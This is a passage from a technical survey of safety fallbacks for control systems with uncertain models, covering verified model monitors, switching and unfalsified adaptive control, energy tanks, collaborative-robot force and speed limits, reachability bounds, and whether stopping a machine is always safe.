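The formula means that if the system starts in the condition "init", it stays in the condition "safe" however often it makes a control decision (ctrl) and then moves for a while according to the differential equations in "plant". Engineers prove such formulas with the program KeYmaera X.

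ModelPlex, an algorithm within KeYmaera X, turns each proved formula into two checks that run during operation:

- The controller monitor accepts a proposed action only if the verified control program allows it in the current state.
- The model monitor compares the states before and after an action, and accepts the change only if the model could have produced it. A rejection invalidates that model.

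Suppose a car is traveling at 10 m/s and its braking deceleration B is uncertain. It needs 10 m to stop under a candidate model with B = 5 m/s², and 25 m under one with B = 2 m/s². Until one of the models has been rejected, the car has to stay at least 25 m from the next obstacle. If it then brakes and slows at 5 m/s², the model monitor rejects the second candidate, and 10 m is enough.

Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with verification-preserving model updates, which change a model's equations, control program and safety proof together so that the new proof holds for the new model. Their library contains five types of update. One replaces an unknown parameter such as B with a measured value, and another replaces worst-case bounds with closer approximations. A third adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's margins to match, while a fourth makes a stationary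 obstacle move in a circle. The last derives linear equations, a controller and a proof from records of earlier runs, so it needs no initial model. Most of this work happens before the machine operates, since new proofs take a lot of computation.

### The safety theorem and its assumption

The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, provided that the learning process meets three conditions:

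1. In every state, at least one action is acceptable under all the remaining models.
2. Every action that the learner takes passes the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
3. A model stays in the set as long as its model monitor accepts what happened.

According to the theorem, the system never reaches an unsafe state if the initial set contains an accurate model, even if nobody knows which one it is. A model is accurate if it has a safety proof and its equations allow every response that the real environment gives to a permitted action. It doesn't have to be exact. If it allows for a range of disturbances, the real disturbance only has to stay within that range.

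The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the current state is safe and the accurate model is still in the set. By the second condition, the next action passes that model's controller monitor, so the model's safety proof guarantees that the next state is safe. The environment's response is consistent with the accurate model, so by the third condition the model stays in the set, and the same argument applies to the following step.

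Wrong models that remain among the candidates make the learner more cautious than necessary, but not unsafe. To discard them sooner, a second version of the algorithm sometimes requires the learner to take a safe action for which the models predict different results. If such an action exists for every wrong model in every state, the probability that any wrong model remains tends to zero. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and Fulton and Platzer give an example in which the condition doesn't hold and the algorithm may not narrow the candidates to the smallest possible set.

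Their first experiment simulated one car following another. An unknown factor multiplied the effect of the following car's acceleration commands, and it could change between training episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the car never crashed. Their earlier method, which used a single model, had 204 more crashes and earned less reward. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then passed a crosswalk that a pedestrian might enter. These two subtasks had different models, so the algorithm restored the full set of candidates between them. Both experiments assumed that the true model was among the candidates, so they confirm the theorem but don't test what happens when its assumption is false.

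### No common action, or no model left

The engineer has to establish the first condition, because the algorithm does not ensure it. Each controller monitor guarantees only that its own model will still have a safe action at the next step, and the models may have no safe action in common. In the plant with unknown wiring, they have none when the state is above the limit of about 0.89 calculated earlier. The learner then has no permitted action and the theorem no longer applies, so the engineer has to keep the state below that limit from the start.

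The other failure occurs when the data refute every candidate. In the published algorithm, an action is available if all the remaining models accept it. If no models remain, every action meets this condition, so the filter allows them all just after the last model has failed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an accurate model is never removed, so an empty set proves that no candidate was accurate. An implementation therefore needs an added rule for this case, such as a separate fallback that acts while the system builds a new model.

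If a plant breaks during operation, the system can end up ruling out every candidate model, even if the engineers foresaw the failure. Suppose a drone has one model for healthy rotors and one for a damaged rotor. In normal flight, the data soon rule out the damaged-rotor model. If a rotor then breaks, the data rule out the healthy-rotor model too, but the system has already discarded the correct one. The system could restore the full set of models after an alarm, as Fulton and Platzer do between subtasks. But their guarantee requires the plant to be in a safe starting state for the next subtask's models, and it may not be in one after a sudden failure.

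A monitor that doesn't allow for sensor noise can also eliminate the right model. One remedy is to include the noise in the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses the same logic to build shields that adapt through statistical inference, which can handle noisy data but gives conclusions that hold only with some probability.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers had developed the other approach, acting on the best fit, long before. Morse (1996), in *Supervisory control of families of linear set-point controllers Part I. Exact matching*, described a "supervisor" that switches among linear controllers until the plant's output approaches a constant target. It assumes that the plant is linear and belongs to one of several known classes. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, in *Overcoming the limitations of adaptive control by means of logic-based switching*, explain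 how such a system works:

1. For each candidate model p, an estimator predicts the plant's output.
2. The error signal e_p is the difference between this prediction and the measured output.
3. A monitoring signal adds up the squared errors. One common form gives less weight to older data: μ_p(t) = ∫ e^(−2λ(t−τ))·e_p(τ)² dτ, taken from time 0 to t.
4. The supervisor applies the controller that belongs to the smallest monitoring signal.

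The supervisor never discards a model, so a candidate that fits badly now can take over after the plant has changed. Hespanha and colleagues simulated an electric motor whose load increased twice and whose rotor resistance later rose from 6 to 8 ohms. The system identified the new values and kept the speed on target, except for brief deviations when the parameters changed.

If two models fit about equally well, noise can make the supervisor alternate rapidly between their controllers. This can destabilize the plant even if each controller would stabilize it alone. For example, suppose the state has two parts, x and y, and the two controllers change it as follows in each step:

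| | New x | New y |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 0.5x + 2y | 0.5y |
| Controller 2 | 0.5x | 2x + 0.5y |

Under controller 1 alone, a plant that starts at (x, y) = (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5), then to (2, 0.25) and (1.5, 0.125), and eventually to zero. Controller 2 does the same with x and y exchanged. But if the supervisor alternates between them at every step, the plant goes from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1), and keeps growing. Each controller temporarily enlarges one part of the state before shrinking it, and the supervisor switches before the shrinking begins, so the other controller enlarges the result.

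One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. In this example, switching every four steps still lets the state grow slowly, but with five steps it shrinks by at least 37% between switches. The other remedy is hysteresis, where the supervisor switches only when another model's monitoring signal is smaller by a set margin. If a candidate matches the plant exactly and there is no noise, hysteresis makes the switching stop after a finite time. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, warns that with noise and unmodeled dynamics the switching may never stop, so the engineer has to prove separately that it is harmless. Hespanha and colleagues describe a basic conflict between following the smallest error closely enough to find a good controller and switching rarely enough to avoid destabilizing the plant.

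### Testing controllers instead of models

If no candidate model is right, the best-fitting one may lead the supervisor to select a controller that destabilizes the real plant. *Safe Adaptive Switching Control* (Stefanovic and Safonov, 2008) calls this model-mismatch instability. Unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and T. C. Tsao set out in 1997, is meant to avoid it by comparing the controllers directly with the data.

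For each candidate controller, the system calculates the command r̃ that would have made this controller produce exactly the recorded inputs u and outputs y. For a controller u = K·(r − y), where r is the command, the answer is r̃ = u/K + y. The system can then work out a cost for controllers that it has never used. A common choice is

V = max (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + α),

where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared inputs up to some moment, the other terms are similar, α is a positive constant, and the maximum is over all moments so far. The cost is high if the controller would have used large inputs or made large errors in following a small command. When the active controller's cost exceeds the lowest one by more than a margin ε, the system switches to the controller with the lowest cost.

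*Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues, 2005) proves that, with suitable costs and controllers, this procedure stabilizes the plant whenever at least one candidate can. The plant may be nonlinear, unstable and of any order. Requiring a stabilizing candidate also restricts the plant, however, so the method is not the assumption-free fallback that the regress argument rules out. For example, if the list for the scalar plant contains only K = 0.5 and K = 2, the theorem covers values of a below 2 and requires an unlimited input.

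### The controller that stayed too long

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, tried the method on this plant with a = 1. Here K = 2 is stabilizing and K = 0.5 is destabilizing. The command was a sine wave, the dwell time was 5 seconds, and the stabilizing controller was active at first. The algorithm still replaced it with the destabilizing one, and a larger starting state made the consequences much worse:

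| Starting state | Time under the destabilizing controller | Largest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4.05 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 50 | 25 s | 55,000 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

The formula for V explains this. At the start, the command is close to zero, so with a large y the stabilizing controller applies u ≈ −2y. Its cost has a numerator of about 5y² and a very small denominator. For K = 0.5, the hypothetical command is 2u + y ≈ −3y, which gives a cost of only about 20/9, or 2.2. Since V is a maximum over time, the stabilizing controller's high cost never comes down, and the bad controller stays in use until its own cost is even higher.

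Dehghani and colleagues also prove that while the recorded signals are bounded, the cost of a destabilizing candidate can remain bounded too. The data then can't show that the candidate is destabilizing until the system has connected it to the plant. They conclude that the system eventually removes a destabilizing controller, but that there is no general limit on how long this may take. They concede that other algorithms might do no better without prior knowledge of the plant. But an engineer who can guarantee that the list contains a stabilizing controller usually has some such knowledge, and the algorithm could use it.

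Safonov and others later reduced the problem by making the algorithm switch less readily. *Improving the Transient Performance of Unfalsified Adaptive Control with Modified Hysteresis Algorithms* (Jin, Siahaan and colleagues, 2014) tests two changes. The first allows a switch only if the active controller's cost also exceeds a threshold M, and the second replaces the fixed margin with a percentage. The paper repeats the 2007 example, this time starting with the destabilizing controller. With the original rule and a fixed margin of ε = 0.1, the output reached the thousands. A threshold of 4 kept it in the hundreds, and a threshold of 6 or a margin of 20% kept it within a few tens. A fixed margin of 1 also worked well, which suggests that the very small margin had caused much of the problem.

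If M is at least as high as the worst cost the best candidate can ever have, the first change limits the number of switches to one less than the number of controllers. This prevents the algorithm from repeatedly returning to a bad controller. However, a destabilizing controller stays in the loop until its cost has grown enough, and a higher threshold keeps it there longer.

Old data cause a further problem when a plant breaks, because they may favor a controller that suited the healthy plant. Jin, Chang and Safonov give recent data more weight, so their algorithm detects the new instability and finds a stabilizing controller sooner. The scheme in Chen and Anderson's *A Combined Multiple Model Adaptive Control Scheme* (2012) returns to candidate models but also monitors how well the active controller performs, so a model's good fit alone doesn't keep its controller in place.

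### Stable in the end or safe throughout

The theorems on unfalsified control guarantee eventual stability. In these theorems, a system is stable if the total size of its signals is at most β times the size of the command plus α, for some constants α and β that the engineer doesn't have to know in advance. The run in which the input exceeded a million is consistent with this definition because the good controller eventually took over.

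A real actuator could not have delivered that input, so the switch to the good controller might have come too late. Suppose the scalar plant has a = 1, |u| ≤ 1 and a command of zero, and starts at x = 0.2 under the controller with K = 0.5. The state grows as 0.2·e^(0.5t) and passes 1 after 3.2 time units, after which no allowed input can bring it back. If the dwell time is 5, this happens before the first switch. A dwell time long enough to prevent harmful switching can therefore be too long for an unstable plant under the wrong controller, and for some plants no dwell time may meet both requirements.

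A fallback must keep the system safe while it searches the candidates. Of the methods described so far, only Fulton and Platzer's theorem guarantees safety at every step of the search. The theorem requires that the candidates include an accurate model with a safety proof, and that some action be safe under all the remaining candidates. Unfalsified control requires only that one controller on the list be stabilizing, but it allows the state to become arbitrarily large during the search.

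### Calculating a dwell time from data

Engineers normally calculate a dwell time from known dynamics. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) show how to calculate it while still learning the dynamics. Their plant has several modes, each with unknown linear dynamics. Someone outside the system chooses the order of the modes and reveals only the next one. The algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the current mode. They compare this to a doctor who chooses the next treatment after seeing how a patient responds, and who could cause harm by switching too early.

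Safety here means that the state doesn't grow from one switch to the next, apart from the effect of noise. More exactly, the expected squared length of the state at a switch must be at most a fraction ᾱ of its value at the previous switch, plus a constant for the noise. The required number of steps in a mode is

τ = (ln ρ + ln χ − ln ᾱ) / (−ln(1 − η)),

or one step if that is larger. Here η is the fraction by which a Lyapunov function for the current mode is certain to fall per step, leaving noise aside. The numbers ρ and χ measure how stretched the Lyapunov functions of the current and next modes are, and so how much the state can grow temporarily. With ρ = χ = 4, η = 0.2 and ᾱ = 0.5, the system has to stay in the mode for 16 steps.

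When the plant enters a mode, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether it has spent enough time in this mode before. The required amount grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the total time.
2. If so, it computes a controller from the data. If not, it uses a fallback controller that is already known to stabilize this mode.
3. It calculates the dwell time from the current controller and the one it would use in the next mode, either of which may be a fallback.
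4. It keeps the controller fixed until the switch, adding small random inputs to learn more about the dynamics, and then updates its estimates.

Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues prove that the safety condition holds with probability at least 1 − 6δ, where the designer chooses δ. They also bound the regret, which is the expected extra cost compared with a controller that knows all the dynamics. Up to constants and logarithms, it is at most

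M^(1/4)·n^(3/4) + m,

where M is the number of modes, n is the number of switches and m counts the switches into modes that are costlier in a particular sense. With 16 modes and 10,000 switches, the first term is 2,000, or 0.2 per switch, and this average keeps falling as n grows. The number of periods under fallback control grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, so the algorithm relies on the fallbacks mainly at the beginning.

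These results assume much more prior knowledge than "unknown dynamics" suggests. Each mode must have a known stabilizing controller and an initial estimate close to its true dynamics, and the system must always know which mode it is in. The safety condition applies to an average at the moments of switching, so it doesn't rule out a collision between switches. For a plant that has just broken, the guarantee would apply only if the engineers had foreseen the failure as one of the modes, prepared a fallback controller for it, and given the system a way to recognize it.

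## Fallbacks that rely only on energy and actuator limits

Some physical facts still hold after the data have refuted every candidate model. For example, a force that opposes motion removes energy, and a motor can exert only limited force. Fallbacks built on such facts require very little knowledge of the plant, but they guarantee less about where it will end up.

### Damping and passivity

A system is passive if it can't give out more energy than it had stored or received. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, define this with a storage function V, which assigns each state an amount of energy that is never negative. A system with input u and output y is passive if, for every input signal and every time t,

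V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫ y·u ds, taken from time 0 to t.

For a body of mass m that moves at speed v under a force F, the input is F, the output is v, and V is the kinetic energy ½mv². Since m·dv/dt = F, the energy changes at the rate dV/dt = F·v. If the fallback applies a damping force F = −d·v, this rate is −d·v², which is negative whenever the body moves. This expression does not contain m, so damping removes energy from a body of any mass.

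If a model has the wrong mass for a damped body, it can still correctly predict that the body's energy will never increase, but it will get the coasting distance wrong. Suppose the model gives a mass m of 4 kg, the speed v is 1 m/s, and the damping d is 8 N·s/m. The model predicts that the speed will fall as e^(−dt/m) and that the body will coast m·v/d, or 0.5 m. If the mass is really 8 kg, the energy still never increases, but the body coasts 1 m. With a wall 0.6 m ahead, an engineer who trusted the model would expect the body to stop 0.1 m short, but it would hit the wall at 0.4 m/s.

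The energy claim also holds when the motor is weak. If the motor can deliver only 4 N of the 8 N that the damping law initially requires, the 4 kg body still slows down from the start, though it now travels 0.625 m.

### What damping still assumes

The fallback needs the correct sign of the velocity. If the sensor is wired backwards, the force pushes the 4 kg body in the direction it is already moving, and its speed doubles every 0.35 seconds. The fallback also needs a working motor, because a failed one removes no energy.

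The claim also assumes that nothing else supplies energy. On a 10-degree slope, gravity pulls the 4 kg body downhill with about 6.8 N, so under damping alone it keeps moving and approaches a steady 0.85 m/s. In the scalar plant from earlier, the drift is such a source, and beyond |x| = 1/a it adds energy faster than any allowed input can remove it.

Finally, the computer has to act quickly. It measures the speed, calculates the damping force and holds it for a time T, during which the speed changes by a factor of 1 − dT/m. For d = 8 and T = 0.2 s, the result depends on the mass:

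| Mass | Speed after each step | Energy after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 0.8 times | 64% |
| 4 kg | 0.6 times | 36% |
| 0.8 kg | −1 times | 100% |
| 0.5 kg | −2.2 times | 484% |

The force stops the 0.5 kg body early in the step and then accelerates it backwards, and each correction is larger than the last. Energy falls only if the mass m is greater than dT/2, which is 0.8 kg here. A digital damper therefore needs a lower bound on the mass, although a weak one. At 1,000 steps per second, the bound is only 4 grams.

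### Energy tanks

Engineers care about passivity because robots often touch things nobody has modeled. If the controlled robot is passive, it interacts stably with any passive environment. Califano and colleagues add that a robot that isn't passive will be unstable when coupled to at least one passive environment.

Many useful commands break passivity, however. A robot arm may imitate a spring, and if the controller raises the stiffness from 100 to 200 N/m while the spring is stretched by 0.1 m, it adds 0.5 J from nowhere. An energy tank allows such commands within a budget. The tank is a number T in the controller's memory, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

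1. The controller proposes a force w, and the algorithm calculates the power w·v that this force would give the robot.
2. It subtracts the energy from T. If the force slows the robot, T rises instead.
3. If T is above a small reserve ε, or the command would raise it, the force goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the algorithm replaces the force with zero.

The controller can then never add more energy than the tank held at the start. A 4 kg body that starts at rest with a 2 J tank can reach at most 1 m/s. If its mass is really 1 kg, the 2 J limit still holds, but the body can reach 2 m/s. The energy calculation uses only force and velocity, so errors in the delivered force or measured velocity affect it, but an error in the mass doesn't.

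A similar gap can exist between a command and the motion it produces. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) uses an energy tank in a robot guide dog whose controller simulates a compliant system and makes the robot follow it. The proof covers only the simulated system unless tracking errors are small enough to neglect, in which case it also covers the robot's actual motion.

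A passive robot can still be dangerous. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) notes that a tank doesn't constrain a learned controller at all until it is empty. A very full tank therefore preserves the proof of passivity without protecting anyone. The energy budget should be close to the minimum that the task requires, and setting it requires knowing the task well. The controller can also release this energy too fast. A robot that releases 2 J in 10 milliseconds delivers 200 W, while a limit of 5 W would spread the same energy over at least 0.4 seconds. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) limits the energy flow from the tank as well as the amount stored, in both training and deployment.

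The cut-off in step 4 isn't always safe. If the rejected command was holding up a load, setting the force to zero lets the load fall.

### Measuring energy and adding damping when needed

An energy tank blocks any command that would use more energy than the tank holds. Time-domain passivity control instead lets the system run and corrects it after it has generated energy. Hannaford and Ryu (2002) introduced the method in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*. Haptic interfaces are devices that let a user feel simulated objects by pushing back against the hand. The computer updates the force of a simulated wall only at intervals, so a stiff wall can return more energy than the user put in, which makes the device vibrate.

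Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002), in *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, describe the algorithm, which has two parts. The passivity observer adds up force times velocity times the sampling interval ΔT, counting energy that enters the simulation as positive. If the total E is negative, the simulation has produced energy. The passivity controller then adds a damping force α·v, with

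α = −E / (ΔT·v²),

which removes exactly the surplus within one interval. If E is zero or more, α is zero and the user feels only the simulated object.

For instance, if the simulation has produced 0.004 J and the handle moves at 0.2 m/s, a system with 1,000 intervals per second adds a force of 20 N for one interval to absorb that energy. At 0.02 m/s it would need 200 N, the strongest force that the device in the first tests could produce. At lower speeds, the device can't absorb the energy in one interval. In a test with a remotely operated arm, the controller's output became noise-like while the arm moved slowly.

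The first test used a simulated block with a stiffness of 90 kN/m, which the user approached at about 200 mm/s. Without the passivity controller, the contact oscillated. With it, the handle settled after about 13 bounces, but the controller did not act during the first eight. The simulation had absorbed energy during the early bounces, and the observer kept this energy in its running total, E, so the simulation could later generate the same amount before E became negative.

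Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset E to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 0.01 seconds, which usually means the user has let go of the object. Contact then settled after about eight bounces, and the controller acted about 200 milliseconds sooner. With other thresholds, the device felt sluggish in free motion or the reset never happened. They acknowledge that the rule adds assumptions and may not suit every simulated environment.

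The first version of the observer's sum also treated the velocity as constant within each interval, although it can change. Ryu, Kim and Hannaford (2004), in *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments*, removed this assumption with a new definition of passivity for sampled systems.

### Force and speed limits for robots near people

Standards committees have set numerical limits of this kind for industrial robots that share a space with workers. The main standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on collaborative robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that this made the rules for collaborative work part of the standard itself. The contact limits are in an annex that BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British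 edition of Part 2, labels "informative". The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether contact is safe depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece.

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, every application must have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s. The European Union listed the new editions as harmonized standards on September 7, 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can presume that their machine meets the legal requirements the standards cover.

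The new edition also defines Class I, a class of weak robots with simpler requirements for their control systems. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the limits for this class as 10 kg, 50 N and 250 mm/s. These are physical limits of the arm that don't depend on its safety software. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new test for measuring the maximum force. A 10 kg arm moving at 250 mm/s has at most about 0.3 J of kinetic energy, not counting its load. No command can make the arm exceed this limit, however wrong the controller's model is.

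Stronger robots need limits in their controllers, and those limits depend on a model of the collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive them step by step. They represent the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the tissue. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed ½·μ·v² of the robot's energy, where v is the speed before contact and 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H. A spring under force F holds F²/(2k), so the force stays below the limit F_max if

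v ≤ (F_max/√k)·√(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

The force limits come mainly from a study of 100 healthy adults, which measured when steady pressure on 29 parts of the body began to hurt. For brief impacts, the standard doubles the limits except at the head. If something traps the body part so that it can't move back, m_H is in effect infinite and the allowed speed is lower. Zanella and colleagues calculated average speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda arm without a tool or load:

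| Body part | Free to move back | Possibly trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Neck | 1.6 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Chest | 1.5 m/s | 0.76 m/s |
| Hand or fingers | 2.2 m/s | 0.57 m/s |

A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit, or whether that part might be trapped, has to assume the worst case for both. With the standard's simple estimate of the robot arm's mass, the speed limit is then about 0.10 m/s.

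The effective mass of the arm, which is the mass a person would feel in a collision, is estimated as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the speed limit may be unsafe where it exceeds the estimate. An unregistered load can also make the limit unsafe. Suppose a trapped hand can tolerate 150 N and has a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, so it can absorb 0.15 J. The speed limit is then 0.27 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg and 0.19 m/s for one with 8 kg.

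An energy tank can enforce the 0.15 J limit. If the arm starts at rest and nothing else supplies energy, a tank holding 0.15 J keeps the impact within the limit whatever the arm's mass, and a heavier arm moves more slowly. But the limit assumes a particular contact area. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle and a foam ball carrying the same energy, and only the needle causes sharp pain. If the robot picks up a pointed tool that its controller doesn't account for, the tank still enforces the limit, but the limit no longer protects the person.

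### How far the state can get in a given time

A maximum force also limits how quickly a machine's motion can change. If the motors can produce no more than 20 N, no other force acts on the machine and its mass is at least 4 kg, its acceleration is at most 5 m/s². After t seconds, the machine is within 2.5·t² meters of where it would have been at constant velocity. That distance is 2.5 cm after 0.1 seconds, 63 cm after half a second and 10 meters after two seconds.

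At 1 m/s, such a machine needs at least 0.46 seconds to hit a wall 1 meter ahead, even if every motor pushes it toward the wall. This bound requires a lower limit on the machine's mass, whereas the coasting distance required an upper limit. If the machine has dropped a 2 kg load, its acceleration can be twice as large, and the 0.46-second bound no longer holds.

An engineer can determine more about where the plant can go by measuring the dynamics at the current state and bounding how fast they change from one state to another. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2019), by Melkior Ornik, distinguishes states that the plant may be able to reach from states that it can certainly reach. A fallback can use the larger set to check what the plant might hit and the smaller one to check whether it can reach a safe state.

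Shafa and Ornik (2024), in *Guaranteed Reachability on Riemannian Manifolds for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, develop the method for plants whose dynamics have changed abruptly. They find the velocities that every plant consistent with the assumptions could produce at each state, then use these velocities to define a new control system. The real plant can reach any state that this system can reach.

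In one dimension, let dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u with |u| ≤ 1. Measurements at x = 0 give f = 0 and g = 1, and physical laws limit the change per unit of x to 1 for f and 0.25 for g. At a positive state x, f may therefore be as low as −x and g as low as 1 − 0.25x. Every plant within these limits can move outward at a speed of at least 1 − 1.25x, and none can exceed 1 + 1.25x. Starting from x = 0, all of them can reach x = 0.57 within one time unit, and none can get past 1.99. The guaranteed range stays below 0.8 no matter how much time is allowed, because the guaranteed speed falls to zero there.

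Full input works for every plant in this example. In general, different plants may need different inputs to reach the same state, so the controller still has to find the right one.

More measurements narrow the range of possible dynamics. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod, Topcu and colleagues, 2020) uses noisy data from one short trajectory, together with whatever side information the engineer has, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics vary or the knowledge that one part of the state doesn't affect another. Its first algorithm, DaTaReach, computes a range for the dynamics at each state and then a set that contains every state the plant could reach. The second, DaTaControl, uses this set to choose inputs as the plant moves.

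Suppose the data show that f is between 0.1 and 0.3 at x = 0, and between 0.8 and 1.0 at x = 1, and that f changes by at most 1 per unit. At x = 0.5, the first measurement allows values from −0.4 to 0.8 and the second allows 0.3 to 1.5, so f must be between 0.3 and 0.8. At x = 2, outside the data, f can be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.0. The bounds from one trajectory are therefore tight only near the states the plant has visited.

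Djeumou and colleagues tested the algorithms on a unicycle model, a quadrotor and an aircraft. After a failure, the trajectory must contain only measurements made since the dynamics changed, because even one older measurement can exclude the true value. The limit on variation must also hold for the damaged plant, and a wheel that rolls from asphalt onto ice, for example, immediately violates that limit.

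### "Model-free" safety

Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, split control into two layers. The first chooses a safe velocity from the robot's position alone, and the second makes the robot follow it. The first layer uses a function h, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and requires that the velocity reduce h no faster than α·h. With α = 0.5 per second, a robot 2 meters from a wall may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 20 cm away at up to 0.1 m/s.

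The theorem assumes that the difference between the actual and the safe velocity shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), up to a constant factor. If λ is greater than α and the robot starts far enough away given its initial velocity error, it never touches the obstacle. Molnar and colleagues ran the same safety layer on a racing drone and a four-legged robot, and both avoided the obstacles. They used α = 0.2 in the tests they describe most fully.

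The method is model-free only in that its safety layer doesn't use the full dynamics. It still assumes that the robot's position changes as the commanded velocity implies, and it assumes a value for λ. For a simple controller that pushes in proportion to the velocity error, Molnar and colleagues calculate λ as the smallest gain divided by the largest inertia. With a gain of 8 N·s/m, λ is 2 per second for the 4 kg body and 1 per second for the 8 kg body, so λ still depends on the mass.

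The simple controller also doesn't achieve the tracking that the theorem requires, because it lags behind the safe velocity, which keeps changing as the robot approaches the wall. Suppose both bodies start 2 meters from the wall at 1 m/s, with α = 0.5. The 4 kg body comes to rest without touching the wall, but the 8 kg body hits it after 3.1 seconds at 0.21 m/s, even though its λ is twice α. For a head-on approach with this controller, λ has to be at least 4α.

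This agrees with a simulation by Molnar and colleagues. With λ at 1, the robot avoided two obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2, but not when α was 0.5 or 1. Their theory gives a weaker guarantee for such imperfect tracking, under which the robot may enter the forbidden region by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. They prove exact tracking in general only for a controller that uses the robot's full equations of motion.

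Using this method as a fallback therefore requires a lower limit on λ that still holds after the failure. A small α makes that limit easier to meet. With α = 0.1 and a gain of 8 N·s/m, the simple controller stops any body of up to 20 kg before the wall, if the body starts at the safe velocity and the motor can deliver the force. But the safe velocity 2 meters from the wall is then only 0.2 m/s, and the robot has to be moving that slowly before the failure.

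## Whether stopping or doing nothing is always safe

A robot moving at 0.2 m/s can usually stop safely. Stopping seems to need no model, because a machine at rest has no motion to predict. "Doing nothing" can refer to several different actions, some of which can make a machine crash.

### Four ways of doing nothing

| Action | Car driving through a bend | Hovering drone |
|---|---|---|
| Set every input to zero | Straightens its wheels and leaves the road | Stops its rotors and falls |
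| Hold the last input | Follows the curve until the road straightens | Hovers until a gust tilts it, then drifts away |
| Cut the power | Coasts, with no motor to steer it | Falls |
| Brake to rest | Stops on the road if the tires grip | Hovers on the spot until the battery is empty |

Even the meaning of a zero input depends on the model's convention. Some drone models define thrust relative to the thrust needed to hover, so zero input means hovering only if the model has the right mass. A drone with a total mass of 2 kg hovers at 19.6 N, but if it drops a 0.5 kg load, the same thrust accelerates it upward at 3.3 m/s².

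When a wireless link loses a command, the actuator can either apply zero input or hold the last command it received. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, calculated the best controller for each rule and found that neither rule is always better, even for plants with a single state variable. Holding makes sense during a maneuver, when the right command changes little from one step to the next, while zero makes sense near the target, where the right command approaches zero. Both rules rely on new commands arriving soon. If a one-variable plant's state grows by a factor of 1.5 per step without control, the zero-input rule can't stabilize it once the link loses more than 1/1.5², or about 44%, of the commands. A fallback that stops sending commands is equivalent to a link that loses all of them, so it can't stabilize this plant.

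Cutting a motor's power is also different from braking it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) describes three categories of stop for industrial machines. Category 0 removes the power at once, and the motor coasts to a stop without braking. Category 1 brakes the motor and then removes the power. Category 2 brakes the motor and leaves the power on so that it can hold its position.

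A powered stop is quicker, but a faulty drive may brake too weakly or even accelerate. If the controller cuts the power after a fixed delay, such a fault can go unnoticed until the delay ends. Werner and colleagues give the example of an unbalanced sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and could break loose. Its controller has to monitor the deceleration throughout the stop and cut the power if the drum isn't slowing as it should.

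### The argument that stopping needs no model

The case for stopping as a universal fallback has four premises:

1. The machine can come to rest.
2. It comes to rest before it hits anything.
3. Once at rest, it stays there.
4. While it is at rest, it harms nobody.

Stopping is safe if all four premises are true. They usually are for a slow robot on a level floor, which makes the argument persuasive. But the first three are claims about the dynamics, and the fourth is a claim about the surroundings.

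### Stopping in time

A car that brakes as hard as its tires allow decelerates at μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tires and road and g is 9.81 m/s². From speed v, it therefore stops within

d = v²/(2μg).

The car's mass cancels out, but the friction doesn't. For a car traveling at 15 m/s toward an obstacle 40 m ahead:

| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
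| 0.8, as on dry asphalt | 14 m | Stops with 26 m to spare |
| 0.3, as on packed snow | 38 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 0.1, as on ice | 115 m | Hits the obstacle at 12.1 m/s |

These distances leave out delays and slopes. If braking starts half a second late, the car travels another 7.5 m first, and with a friction coefficient of 0.3 it hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s. With a coefficient of 0.1, a car going down a 10% grade can't slow down at all, so the assumption that it can come to rest is false.

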